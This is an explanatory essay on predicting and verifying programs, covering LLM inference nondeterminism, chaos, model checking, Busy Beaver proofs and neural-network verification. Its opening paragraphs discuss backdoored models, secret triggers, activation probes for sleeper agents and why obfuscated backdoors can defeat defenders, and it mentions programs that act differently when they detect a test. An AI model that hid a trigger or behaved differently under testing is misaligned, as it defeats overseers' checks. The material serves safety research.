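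In *Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation* (2024), Paul Christiano, Jacob Hilton and colleagues at the Alignment Research Center study a defender who tries to recognise the secret input, or trigger, when it arrives. They assume that the attacker's method must work for a randomly chosen trigger. If the defender can efficiently learn functions of the relevant type from examples, he can train a fresh copy on the suspect program's replies to random inputs. These inputs will almost never include the trigger, so the copy will respond to it normally. If the copy and the original disagree on a new input, that input may be the trigger. But if indistinguishability obfuscation is possible, no efficient defence works for programs in general.

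Backdoors that come from ordinary training may be easier to detect. *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (Anthropic, 2024) reported that a simple linear test on a language model's internal activations could detect when the model was about to misbehave. Given one prompt with the trigger and one without, the test ranked them correctly more than 99% of the time. The researchers trained the backdoors in without trying to hide them from such a test, so the result is little evidence about backdoors that a developer hides with cryptography. The test also needs access to the activations while the model runs, so someone who sees only the replies cannot use it.

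## What an exact copy can and cannot tell

A bank that cannot find the backdoor in its loan model can still predict what the model will do with any particular application by running a copy of the model on that application. The copy has the same backdoor and will approve the same altered applications. Exact simulation doesn't require understanding the program, so it works on obfuscated code too. But each run gives the response to only one input history, and the prediction is reliable only if everything that affects the response is the same for the copy as for the original.

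### What has to match

| What must match | How a mismatch can arise |
|---|---|
| Code or weights | The provider has updated the model |
| Internal state | The copy starts fresh, while the original has been running for a month |
| Inputs and their timing | Two messages arrive in the opposite order |
| Random numbers | The copy uses a different seed, the number from which a program generates its "random" numbers |
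| Arithmetic | The copy's processor rounds differently |

If two copies of a deterministic program start in the same state and receive the same inputs, they will be in the same state after every step.

Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, apply this argument to language models, which write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software around it normally uses a pseudorandom number to pick one. If two copies have the same text and the same random number, they pick the same token, so they have the same text at the next step. Hydari and Iqbal provide a script that loads the small model GPT-2 twice, gives both copies the same seed, and checks at each of forty steps that they picked the same token.

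If a copy ever behaves differently from its original, something about the copy or its inputs did not match. This is true even of a program that would change its behaviour if it detected a test, because a copy with identical inputs cannot distinguish the test from the original run.

Some mismatches are easy to overlook. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) points out that cloud providers may replace a model without changing its name, so a customer who repeats a prompt may unknowingly send it to a different model. Timing also matters when a program handles several streams of input. Suppose a bank account holds £100, and a deposit of £50 and a withdrawal of £120 arrive within the same millisecond. If the program handles the deposit first, both go through and the balance is £30. If it handles the withdrawal first, it refuses the withdrawal, accepts the deposit, and the balance is £150. Debugging tools such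 as Mozilla's rr therefore record everything a program receives from the operating system and the exact points at which anything interrupts it. A programmer can then replay a failure that happened only once.

### How small differences grow

In 1961 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz restarted a weather simulation from the middle of an earlier run, using numbers from the printout. According to the American Physical Society, the computer held .506127 where the printout showed only .506. In Lorenz's own account, quoted in Physics Today's *Chaos at fifty*, the new run at first repeated the old one, but the differences then doubled about every four days of simulated time, and all resemblance disappeared somewhere in the second month.

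When differences grow like this, an initial error δ₀ becomes roughly δ₀e^(λt) after time t. The number λ, called the Lyapunov exponent, measures how fast nearby states move apart on average. A forecast stays within a tolerance Δ until about

t = ln(Δ/δ₀) / λ.

In Lorenz's simulation, the error doubled every four days, so λ = (ln 2)/4, or about 0.17 per day. The initial error was 0.000127. If we count the resemblance as lost when the difference reaches 0.5, the formula gives 48 days, which fits Lorenz's account. Because the time depends on the logarithm of the initial error, making that error a thousand times smaller adds only about 40 days.

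If Lorenz had typed in every digit the computer held, the initial error would have been zero and the two runs would have matched for as long as they ran. Chaos limits forecasts made from approximate copies, but people can copy a digital program exactly.

Nobody can copy the atmosphere exactly, and even a nearly exact copy might not extend forecasts much. Palmer (2024), in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, writes that the equations of fluid flow, although deterministic, seem to rule out forecasts beyond a fixed horizon, however small the initial error. This can happen if smaller errors grow faster. Suppose the first halving of the initial error extends the forecast by one day, the second by half a day, the third by a quarter of a day, and so on. The total extension then never reaches two days.

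### Language models at temperature zero

Setting a language model's "temperature" to zero takes out the random numbers and makes it always pick the most probable token. The same prompt can still produce different texts. In September 2025, Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reported a test in which a large Qwen model, set to temperature zero, was given the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times and produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 runs were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then, partway through a sentence about where Feynman was born, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

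The differences come from rounding. Computers store most fractional numbers with a limited number of significant digits, so a sum can depend on the order of the additions. With three digits, for example, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. But if we add the two 4s first, we get 1,000 + 8, which rounds to 1,010. A model's probabilities depend on a huge number of such sums.

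In language models, the order of the additions usually depends on the batch size, which is the number of requests the server is processing together. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example in which two cores of a graphics chip have to add up a, b, c and d. With one request, each core adds one pair, and the chip computes (a + b) + (c + d). With four requests, each core handles whole requests, and the chip computes ((a + b) + c) + d. People often say instead that the order changes because the chip's many cores finish at unpredictable times and the chip adds their results as they arrive, but when Thinking Machines multiplied the same two large tables of numbers a thousand times, the results were identical to the last bit.

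The batch size depends on how busy the server is, which users can't see, so for them it is a hidden input, like another person's transactions on a shared bank account. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that the number of other requests affected results, but their content never did. The only results that could not be repeated under identical conditions came from some compressed models, where the cores added numbers in whatever order they finished.

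Most rounding errors don't change the text. In *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026) made tiny changes to the inputs of two models. Most of the changes had no effect on the models' internal results, but a few made them jump. Such jumps can change the text when two tokens are almost tied. Near one tie, the researchers tried inputs about a ten-billionth apart, and about 16% of neighbouring inputs gave different winning tokens.

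Once one token differs, the rest of the text usually differs too, because every later token depends on it. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 prompts one at a time and then again on a busy server. The two outputs for a prompt often matched for hundreds of tokens, but after the first difference they rarely matched for more than a few tokens at a time.

A model can word its response differently and still reach the same answer. In *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, Jones (2026) ran a model twice on 256 school maths problems at temperature zero, first in batches of 16 and then in batches of 8. Only 2.3% of the final answers changed.

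Jones also tested whether the horizon formula applies to rounding errors in a language model. In ordinary generation, picking a single token discards most small differences in the probabilities. Jones preserved them by feeding back a weighted average of all the possible next tokens. Depending on the settings, the model then either settled into a loop of text or behaved chaotically. When only the batches changed, 190 of 192 chaotic runs moved more than 1% away from their repeats, at close to the step the formula gives. Of the 192 looping runs, 182 stayed within 1% for all 1,500 steps. When the batch shapes were the same, every run matched its repeat exactly. The experiment supports the account of chaos and rounding, but in ordinary generation texts separate where the most likely tokens are nearly tied.

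### The price of repeatability

Engineers can remove the effect of batch size by making the chip add numbers in the same order for every batch. When Thinking Machines did this, all 1,000 of its Feynman texts were identical. But no single order is fastest for every batch size, so the server slows down. In a separate test, Thinking Machines' server took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 short texts in the usual way and 42 to 55 seconds with the fixed order. Gond and colleagues found that when one of eleven requests needed a repeatable result, a server's total output fell from 931 to 415 tokens a second. Zhao and colleagues measured losses of up to 74%.

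Other methods are faster. Zhao and colleagues process each prompt alone and then pad every batch to the same size while the model writes its replies. This produced 15% to 324% more text per second than the fixed order did. Gond and colleagues let the server write quickly, then recheck the text in groups of a fixed size and redo only what follows a mismatch. Cankaya notes that the developer DeepSeek reports hardly any slowdown from the fixed-order routines in its V4 model. The slowdown therefore seems to depend mostly on how much engineering goes into the fix.

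Zhao and colleagues' guarantee doesn't apply if the hardware, software version or number format changes. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) reports that the same model, prompt and software can produce different text on different types of graphics chip. It describes a method that makes the model's linear layers, which do most of the arithmetic, give identical results on three types of chip. Cankaya wrote a program that runs on ordinary processors and imitates how four NVIDIA chips round. In a test of one part of a small model, the program reproduced all 71 million intermediate values. A copy can therefore run on different hardware if its builder knows exactly how the original hardware does arithmetic.

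The software used to run a model can affect its answers more than rounding does. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) compared six such programs, using the same model at temperature zero on a standard test of school maths problems. The scores ranged from 73.3% to 84.8%, although each program reproduced its own score exactly. Five of the six scored within about one point of each other, so most of the gap came from the sixth, Ollama, and probably had a larger cause than rounding.

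### Simulating everything around the program

An AI agent searches the web, runs code and writes to people, and what comes back becomes its next input. Hydari and Iqbal describe a customer-support agent handling a refund dispute, where a difference of a few tokens can determine whether it looks up the order or passes the case to a human. Fixing the seed makes the agent's choices repeatable, but a web page or a database can still change. To repeat a run exactly, a developer has to freeze or record everything the agent received.

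A recording is enough only while the copy does what the original did. Suppose a developer changes one sentence in the agent's instructions and replays last week's dispute. If the new version asks the customer for a photograph and the old version didn't, the recording contains no reply. The developer then has to make up a reply, and the rest of the run shows how the agent would treat an invented customer.

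In a live dispute, the replies don't exist yet, so to predict the agent's next ten steps exactly, the predictor would need copies of the database, the customer and anyone the customer might talk to before replying. It can easily copy the database, but not the customer. If the other party is a program and its owner hands over its code and present state, the predictor can run it alongside the agent. This can still fail if the two programs try to predict each other by exact simulation. Like Scriven's predictor and the person determined to frustrate him, they can't both have enough time to finish.

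A program's surroundings also include the hardware, which affects how fast the program runs. Two runs can produce the same output at different speeds, depending for example on what is in the processor's cache, a small, fast memory for recently used data. In *Determinism, Complexity, and Predictability in Computer Performance*, Garland, James and Bradley (2013) tried to forecast performance without simulating the machine. They measured how often the processor failed to find data in its cache and how many instructions it completed per clock cycle. To make a forecast, they found the past moment whose readings most resembled the latest ones and predicted the readings that had followed it.

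They tried to forecast 4,000 readings for each of four programs. The table gives the typical error as a share of the range of the readings:

| Program | Cache misses | Instructions per cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Fills a table column by column | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| Fills a table row by row | 3.2% | 7.8% |
| gcc, a compiler | 14.2% | 20.3% |
| sphinx3, speech recognition | 20.3% | 36.7% |

Garland and colleagues also measured how much pattern the order of high and low readings had. The cache readings of gcc and sphinx3 had almost no pattern. The column-filling program was chaotic, yet the method forecast it well.

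The study covered only four programs, and the two simple ones ran on a different processor from the two complex ones, which may account for some of the difference. Each forecast used only one series of readings. The results show that a deterministic computer can look almost random to an observer with that little information, but someone who knew the machine's full state might predict it much better. Garland and colleagues point out that using more data also takes more time. A forecast that takes half a second is useless for controlling a processor that completes millions of steps in that time.

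### Foresight and replay

An exact simulation gives foresight only if it finishes before the original acts. If a program needs no further input, a copy that runs ten times as fast can produce an hour of the original's output in six minutes. But if the program is waiting for someone to press a button, the copy has to wait too, or be run on every possible press. That may work for the next press or two, but there are soon too many possible sequences to simulate.

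A slow copy can still give foresight if the original can wait. A company can spend a weekend testing a software update on a copy of its database, and install the update on Monday if nothing goes wrong. Developers of language models usually test them on the same kind of chips they will use to serve customers, so the copies run no faster than the originals. Testing a prompt before release produces the same reply a customer would have received, but nobody acts on it and the developer can still change the model.

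If the original can't be paused and the copy runs no faster, the copy can only replay what the original has already done. A replay can still be useful, because an investigator can change one input and run the copy again. If the support agent still refuses a refund after the investigator removes an angry message from the customer, the refusal didn't depend on that message. A copy of the Lavi fighter's software could have answered Harel's question about what a button did, but only for one set of circumstances at a time.

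Cankaya proposes using replays to enforce agreements that limit AI development. An inspector would recompute a random sample of a data centre's work to check that its operator had run the declared model in the declared way. The operator would have to record the batch size at every step so that the inspector could reproduce the results. The sample could be 3,200 texts a day, averaging 6,000 tokens each, from a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token. Cankaya estimates that recomputing it would take about three large CPUs, or at least thirty after allowing for the extra work of imitating graphics chips. If the operator misreported one text in a thousand, the inspector would have a 96% chance of catching at least one.

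### Simulating people

To predict an agent that deals with people, someone might try to simulate the people too. In *Nonperson Predicates* (2008), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that a detailed enough simulation of a person may itself be a person. If asked whether it was conscious, it would answer yes for much the same reasons as the original. An AI looking for the most accurate model of human behaviour might try billions of such simulations and delete those that predicted badly, which could amount to killing billions of people. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later used the term "mind crime" for the mistreatment of minds inside a computer.

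Yudkowsky wanted a test that an AI could apply to a model before running it. The test must return 1 for every person and may return 1 or 0 for anything else, so a result of 0 guarantees that the model is not a person. A test that always returns 1, like the program checker that always answers "don't know", meets this requirement, but it would stop the AI from running any model. Yudkowsky had no better test. One reader objected that being a person may be a matter of degree, in which case a yes-or-no test would need an arbitrary threshold.

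The argument assumes that carrying out the right computation is enough for consciousness. The philosopher John Searle rejected this assumption, remarking that a simulated rainstorm doesn't leave anyone wet. If Searle is wrong and some AI system is conscious, each exact rerun of that system would repeat whatever it experienced the first time.

Most forecasts of what people will do don't need such detailed models. A railway company can use past ticket sales to predict how many passengers will take the 8.15 on Monday, without simulating anyone's thoughts.

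## Proving what a program will do on every input

Each run of a copy of a program shows what it does on one input history, but a proof can cover every history. The rule that the lamp on Turing's wheel always stays out for at least two readings was a small example.

### Two traffic lights

Suppose a program controls the lights where a north–south road crosses an east–west road. Each light is red or green, and the program also stores which road has the turn. Once a second it reads two sensors, which detect cars waiting on each road, and then applies one of three rules:

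1. If the road with the turn has a red light, turn that light green.
2. If the road with the turn has a green light and a car is waiting on the other road, turn the light red and give the other road the turn.
3. Otherwise, change nothing.

At the start, both lights are red and it is the north–south road's turn. The two sensors allow four inputs each second, so there are 4^3600, or about 10^2167, possible input histories in an hour. Nobody could test them all, but a short argument shows that the lights are never both green.

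Knowing that the lights aren't both green now isn't enough to prove that they won't both be green a second later. If the north–south light were green while the east–west road had the turn, rule 1 would turn the east–west light green as well. The program never gets into that state, but "not both green" doesn't exclude it.

The stronger statement that the road *without* the turn has a red light does exclude it. This statement is an invariant, which means it is true at the start and stays true after every step, whatever the inputs. Rule 1 changes only the light of the road with the turn, so the other light stays red. Rule 2 turns the only green light red before passing the turn, so both lights are red. Rule 3 changes nothing. Since one of the roads is always without the turn, at least one light is always red.

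We can also check the property by listing the states. Two lights and a turn allow eight combinations, but the program can reach only four of them:

| State | North–south | East–west | Turn | Next, if a car waits on the road without the turn | Next, if none does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | red | red | north–south | B | B |
| B | green | red | north–south | C | B |
| C | red | red | east–west | D | D |
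| D | red | green | east–west | A | D |

No row has two green lights. But a program that kept both lights red forever would pass this test, so the engineer also needs to prove that every waiting car eventually gets a green light. The table shows this as well. The longest wait for an east–west car starts in state A and lasts three seconds, while the program goes through B and C to D.

### Letting a computer do the checking

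In 1977 Amir Pnueli proposed stating such properties in temporal logic, which adds words about time to ordinary logic. G means "at every moment from now on", and F means "now or at some later moment". If n and e stand for "the north–south light is green" and "the east–west light is green", the first property is G not (n and e). For the east–west road, the second property is G (w implies F e), where w stands for "a car is waiting on the east–west road".

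In 1981 Edmund Clarke and Allen Emerson showed how a computer can check formulas like these, and Jean-Pierre Queille and Joseph Sifakis did so independently a year later. The method is called model checking. The checker starts from the initial state, follows every possible input to the next states, and continues until it finds no new ones. If it reaches a state with two green lights, it prints the inputs that led there, which an engineer can replay. To check the second property, it looks for a loop in which a car waits and the light never turns green. It only needs to look for loops because the program has finitely many states.

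The difficulty is the number of states. A system of a hundred crossings, each with three yes-or-no variables, has 2^300 combinations, or about 2 × 10^90. Checking one crossing is enough if they don't affect one another, but otherwise the checker may have to consider them together. In 1990 Clarke, Kenneth McMillan and colleagues reported checking systems with more than 10^20 states by representing whole sets of states with compact formulas.

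Patrick and Radhia Cousot took a different approach in 1977 with abstract interpretation, which replaces the exact states with a simpler description that covers all of them and possibly others. If no error is possible under the simpler description, none is possible in the program. The analysis is fast, but it can give false alarms. Suppose an analyser records only which values each variable can take. For the crossing, it finds that each light can be red or green and that either road can have the turn, so it can't rule out two green lights and reports an error that never happens. An analyser that also recorded how the lights depend on the turn would avoid this false alarm, but would have to compute more.

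With enough tuning, engineers can eliminate false alarms when analysing large programs. In 2003 an analyser called Astrée, developed by the Cousots and colleagues, proved that the main flight-control software of the Airbus A340, about 132,000 lines of code, was free of certain errors, such as dividing by zero. The proof covered every input the software could receive. It did not show that the aircraft would respond sensibly to the pilot, which is what Harel had asked the Lavi engineers about. A yearly competition now tests automatic tools for ordinary C and Java programs, and *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB* (2026) covers the fifteenth.

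### 181 million machines

The search for the fifth Busy Beaver number produced the largest collection of programs that people have proved, one by one, either to halt or to run forever. The number is the most steps a five-state Turing machine can take before halting, if it uses only the symbols 0 and 1 and starts on an endless tape of 0s. In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a machine that halts after 47,176,870 steps. To prove that this was the record, somebody had to show that every other five-state machine either halts within that many steps or never halts. In 1990 the computer scientist Allen Brady predicted that nobody would ever prove it.

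*Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes how an online collaboration of mostly amateur researchers finished the proof in 2024. A five-state machine has ten instructions, one for each combination of state and symbol, and there are about 16.7 trillion ways to fill them in. The researchers started with a blank list of instructions and ran the machine until it needed one that was missing. They then tried each way of filling in that instruction, ran the resulting machines, and so on. They didn't have to fill in instructions that a machine never needed, since those don't affect what it does. Skipping them and using some symmetries left 181,385,789 machines.

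| How the proof settled them | Machines |
|---|---|
| Ran them until they halted | 48,379,894 |
| Found a loop | 126,994,099 |
| Tracked the symbols near the head | 6,005,142 |
| Other general methods | 6,641 |
| Wrote individual proofs | 13 |

Exact simulation identified the machines that halt, all but 183 of which stopped within 4,100 steps. Simulation alone could not prove that the other 133 million run forever, so the researchers wrote programs called deciders, which try to prove that a machine never halts and return "unknown" if they fail. The halting theorem implies that no decider can work for every Turing machine.

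The loop decider runs a machine for a limited number of steps and records the state, the symbol read and the position of the head, the part that reads and writes the tape. It looks for a sequence of states and symbols that occurs twice in a row. If the head was in the same place at the start of both occurrences, the machine will repeat the sequence forever. If the head had moved along the tape, the decider checks that it was at the same end of the used part of the tape both times, with only 0s beyond it. A few thousand steps of simulation can therefore prove that a machine will run forever.

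Another decider settled 99.89% of the endless machines that the loop decider had left over. It stores only a small window of the tape at a time, made up of the machine's state, the symbol under the head and a few symbols on each side. Suppose the machine is in state B and reads 0, with 011 to its left and 100 to its right. It writes 1, moves right and enters state C. It now reads 1, with 111 to its left. The symbols to its right are 00 followed by one that was outside the old window, so the decider looks up every right-hand group beginning with 00 that it has recorded so far, such as 000 and 001, and adds a new window for each.

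The decider repeats this, going back over old windows when it finds new groups, until nothing new appears. The collection then includes every window the machine can produce, and usually some that it can't. If none of them leads to a missing instruction, the machine never halts. This method is abstract interpretation, and "the current window is in the collection" is an invariant. The method can give false alarms, because a window that the machine never produces may lead to a missing instruction, and the decider must then return "unknown".

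All these methods failed on thirteen machines. One of them, Skelet #1, settles into a loop, but only after more than 5.41 × 10^51 steps, and the loop is more than eight billion steps long. No computer could reach the loop by running the machine step by step, so the researchers had to prove how the machine would get there.

A contributor known only as mxdys put the whole argument into Coq, a program that checks proofs. Coq goes through all 181 million machines in about 45 minutes on 13 processor cores. A sceptic has to trust Coq and read the 121-line file that states the theorem, but doesn't have to trust mxdys. BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026), the researchers' monthly newsletter, reports that Marcelo Fornet used Claude in July 2026 to translate nearly all of the proof into Lean, another proof checker. It says the proofs for the last two machines followed within two weeks.

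### Machines that nobody can settle yet

The record-holding machine does simple arithmetic. Brubaker's *Why Busy Beaver Hunters Fear the Antihydra* explains the rule, which Pascal Michel proved in 1993 to be a correct description of the machine. The machine starts with x = 0 and repeatedly divides x by 3 to find the remainder. If the remainder is 0, it replaces x with (5x + 18)/3. If the remainder is 1, it replaces x with (5x + 22)/3, and if it is 2, the machine halts. The values are 0, 6, 16, 34 and so on up to 12,284, the first to leave remainder 2. Fourteen short calculations therefore show that the machine halts, without the need to simulate its 47 million steps.

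A six-state machine called Antihydra does similar arithmetic, but nobody knows whether it halts. It starts with x = 8. If x is even, it replaces x with 3x/2, and if x is odd, with (3x − 1)/2. It halts if odd values ever outnumber even ones by more than two to one. The first ten values are 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90, 135, 202 and 303, of which seven are even and three odd. Brubaker reports that researchers have followed it for more than 270 billion steps, and that the two counts are still close to equal.

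Blanchard and colleagues quote an estimate that Antihydra has less than a one in 10^224,000,000 chance of ever halting if each value of x is odd or even at random, like a coin toss. But x follows a fixed rule, and they warn that bad models of this kind have predicted that a machine was certain to halt when it provably never does. A proof that Antihydra never halts would need an invariant showing that the odd count never gets high enough for it to halt, and nobody has found one. The problem resembles the Collatz conjecture, which has remained unproved since the 1930s, although solving one would not automatically solve the other.

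Larger machines can encode famous problems. A 25-state machine halts if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is false. In September 2026, Joseph Shunia posted a 120-state machine that halts if and only if the Riemann hypothesis is false, according to BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026) for that month. Two months later, mathematicians using AI proved the hypothesis, so this machine never halts. Blanchard and colleagues also mention a 748-state machine that searches for a contradiction in the standard axioms of set theory. By Gödel's theorem, those axioms can't prove that the machine will never find one, unless they are contradictory.

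Nobody expects to know the sixth Busy Beaver number soon. It is so large that there aren't enough atoms in the cosmos to hold its digits (Quanta Magazine, 2025). But the list of unsettled six-state machines is shrinking quickly, partly thanks to AI. Counting equivalent machines once, mxdys had 964 left on 8 September 2026, 797 at the end of that month, and 608, still including Antihydra, on 30 October, according to the newsletter and BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)*. Blanchard and colleagues predict that nobody will ever prove the value, although they know that Brady's earlier prediction failed.

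### Neural networks

Similar methods can prove how a neural network will behave on a whole range of inputs. A verification query consists of a network, a set of allowed inputs and a condition on the outputs. For example, the query may be whether a network that reads handwritten digits will still recognise a particular 7 if every pixel becomes slightly lighter or darker. The verifier either finds an altered picture that the network misreads or proves that there is none.

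Many networks are built from ReLU units, which return their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Consider a network that takes a number x between −1 and 1 and returns ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Suppose we want to prove that its output never exceeds 1.5. Each unit returns at most 1, so adding the two bounds proves only that the output is at most 2. But if we treat positive and negative x separately, one of the units returns 0 in each case, and the output is at most 1. The best verifiers likewise start with rough bounds, and where those aren't good enough, they split the problem into cases and try again. With n units, there are up to 2^n cases.

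Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample to a given property is NP-complete. One way to see why is to turn any 3-SAT problem into a network. Each yes-or-no variable becomes an input between 0 and 1, where 1 means yes. For each input x, the network computes ReLU(2x − 1) + ReLU(1 − 2x), which equals 1 only if x is 0 or 1. For a condition such as "a or b or not c", it computes 1 − ReLU(c − a − b). This is 0 for the one combination of 0s and 1s that breaks the condition (a = 0, b = 0, c = 1) and 1 for all others.

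The network then adds up all these results, none of which can exceed 1. With 50 variables and 200 conditions, its output can reach 250 if and only if some setting satisfies every condition. A fast method for answering all such queries would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly. But checking a proposed counterexample takes only one run of the network.

Particular queries can still be easy, as an annual competition shows. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winning tool solved 3,164 of the 3,373 queries in the main track, producing proofs for 1,982 and counterexamples for 1,182. The runner-up, which two researchers built with Claude Code in two months, solved 3,108.

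The largest network in the competition, an image classifier, had 138 million parameters, but some queries about it allowed only a single pixel to change. The vision transformers, which are closer in design to language models, had at most 76,000 parameters because their designers deliberately kept them small. The queries about them allowed each colour value in a tiny picture to change by 1/255. A language model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token is more than a million times larger than these transformers.

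A verifier's verdict of "proved" is also less certain than Coq's. Eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and one of the leading tools gave 94 such answers. Many verifiers also ignore rounding, which can matter when two outputs are almost tied. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check.

### Shorter proofs from understanding a model

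Most competition queries concern small changes to one input, but *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) tries to prove how often a model is right over all its inputs. The models are very small transformers that read a few numbers and should return the largest. Four numbers, each from 0 to 63, give 64^4, or about 17 million, possible inputs. Running the model on all of them proves its exact accuracy, but each additional number multiplies the work by 64.

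Understanding how the model works can shorten the proof. If the model gives the most attention to the largest number and then copies that number to its output, a proof can bound how much any smaller number could interfere by working through only the 4,096 pairs of numbers instead of whole inputs. This guarantees a minimum accuracy, which is usually below the true accuracy. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) points out that the proof also tests the explanation of how the model works, because a faithful explanation gives a shorter proof and a better guarantee.

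The main obstacle is the part of the model that the explanation leaves out. Suppose a hundred small leftover terms each shift the output up or down by 0.01. If their signs are random, they typically add up to about 0.1. A proof has to allow for the worst case, in which they all have the same sign and add up to 1, which could make the guarantee worthless. In a larger model, such errors also build up from layer to layer. The experiments show that understanding a model can shorten a proof, but they used single-layer models and a toy task, so they give little reason to expect proofs about language models soon. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, note that people can often estimate a quantity confidently even when they have no feasible way to prove bounds on it.

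### Deciding what to prove

Even a perfect verifier needs a precise property to check. Engineers would like to prove that a road-sign classifier recognises everything a person would recognise as a stop sign, but nobody can write that condition as a formula. Instead, they prove that small changes to the pixels of particular photographs don't change the classifier's answer. A sticker on the sign may change a few pixels a lot, which the proof doesn't cover.

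Another approach is to build a model of the outside world and include it in the proof. One network in the competition steers an aircraft along a taxiway using camera images. Its designers put a second network in front of it, which generates an image from the aircraft's position, its heading, and two numbers that represent varying conditions. A verifier can then prove properties that hold for every position and heading in a given range. But the proof covers only images that the second network can generate, so it excludes a wet taxiway at dusk if that network never produces one.

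"Does no harm" is much harder to define. If someone asks a language model how much of a sleeping drug is dangerous, the same correct answer could help a nurse prevent an overdose or help a poisoner cause one, so no property of the text alone can separate the two cases. A definition would have to account for who is reading and what they will do next. A model that refused every request would avoid helping the poisoner, but it would also fail the nurse.

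*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes that developers nevertheless aim for proofs. A developer would supply a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which effects on it are acceptable, and a verifier to show that the AI system stays within the specification. The guarantee could be a limit on the probability of harm. The paper argues that developers should have to show that their systems are safe, because people already demand strict safety standards for critical infrastructure and AI systems may soon be at least as dangerous. A proof also has an advantage over any number of tests, since it would cover the one input in 10^15 that opens a hidden lock. And because a small program can check a proof, people could accept one written by an AI they don't trust.

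A guarantee is only as good as the model of the world behind it. Engineers have good models of aircraft and electrical circuits, but nobody has one that predicts how millions of people will respond to what an AI tells them. A capable system that optimises strongly for its goal may also find harmful actions that the specification doesn't exclude. And the largest transformers in the verification competition are tiny compared with the systems that worry people most. Better provers, including AI ones, may make it possible to verify larger systems, but developers can't use them to find what the specification left out.

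The proposal is more convincing when the harm is easy to define and a small program can prevent it. Suppose a city wants an AI to manage its traffic. Engineers could let the AI send requests to the three-rule program in place of the sensor readings, without proving anything about the AI itself. The invariant holds for every input history, so the two lights will never both be green, whatever the AI requests. But the proof that every waiting car gets a green light relied on accurate sensor readings. If the AI never reports a car on the east–west road, the light there will stay red.

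## Predicting broad patterns and goals instead of exact outputs

The gas law, pV = nRT, gives the air pressure in a room from the room's volume, its temperature and the amount of air, without tracking every molecule, which nobody can do. *Mastering Uncertainty* (2025) uses this example against Wolfram's idea of computational irreducibility, arguing that a system can look unpredictable at one scale and be regular at another. It also claims that irreducibility only reflects a failure to find the right variables. That claim is too strong, because the gas law doesn't help someone who needs to know the positions of the molecules.

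In physics, coarse-graining means replacing a detailed description with a simpler one that evolves by its own rule. Many simpler descriptions have no such rule. Suppose we describe Turing's wheel only by whether its lamp is on. With the lever free, "on" always leads to "off", but "off" can lead to either, depending on the wheel's position, which the description leaves out.

### Zooming out from cellular automata

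The physicists Israeli and Goldenfeld (2004), in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, tried to coarse-grain all 256 elementary cellular automata. They divided the row of cells into blocks of N cells, chose a table that turns each possible block into a single coarse cell, and looked for a new rule for the coarse row. For every starting row, running the original automaton for N steps and then applying the table had to give exactly the same result as applying the table first and running the new rule for one step. *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* (2006) gives a fuller account.

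Under Rule 146, a cell becomes 1 if it and both its neighbours are 1, or if it is 0 and exactly one neighbour is 1. The resulting pattern looks random. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped cells into blocks of three and counted a block as a coarse 1 only if all three cells were 1. Under the rule, three adjacent 1s can only come from five adjacent 1s one step earlier, which can only come from seven, and those from nine. So a block is all 1s after three steps exactly when it and the blocks on either side were all 1s at the start.

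The coarse row then follows a very simple rule, Rule 128, in which a cell stays 1 only if both its neighbours are also 1. A stretch of a hundred coarse 1s surrounded by 0s loses one at each end per coarse step, so we can work out without running either automaton that it will be gone after fifty coarse steps, or 150 steps of Rule 146.

The coarse row leaves out everything smaller than a full block of 1s. Israeli and Goldenfeld replaced one block in the starting row with a different block that also counts as a coarse 0. The change kept spreading through the detailed pattern, but the coarse row stayed the same. They call such details relevant, because they affect what the original automaton does later. Other details stop having any effect after a few steps, so a coarse-graining can drop them without losing anything that lasts. With blocks of eleven cells, for example, 652 of the 2,048 possible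 blocks are unnecessary for this reason.

Rule 184 is a simple model of traffic on a single lane. Each cell holds a 1 for a car or a 0 for empty road, and a car moves forward if the cell ahead is empty. If we group the cells in pairs and record only whether each pair holds no cars, one or two, the resulting coarse row follows its own rule. It shows where the road is empty, where traffic flows and where it is jammed, which is enough detail for most drivers.

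In this way Israeli and Goldenfeld coarse-grained 240 of the 256 automata, including Rule 110, which can carry out any computation. But some of the coarse descriptions are nearly empty, which makes the total less impressive. One for Rule 110 uses blocks of five cells and counts only the block 01010 as a coarse 1. Rule 110 never produces that block, so the forecast that the coarse row will contain only 0s after the first step is always right, but it predicts only the absence of one small pattern.

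Israeli and Goldenfeld also describe an automaton in which each cell holds a letter and a digit. The letters follow Rule 110 and the digits follow Rule 128. Because of the letters, the automaton as a whole is as hard to predict as Rule 110, but the digits alone are easy to predict. The example is artificial, but it proves that a process with no general shortcut can have a feature that is easy to forecast.

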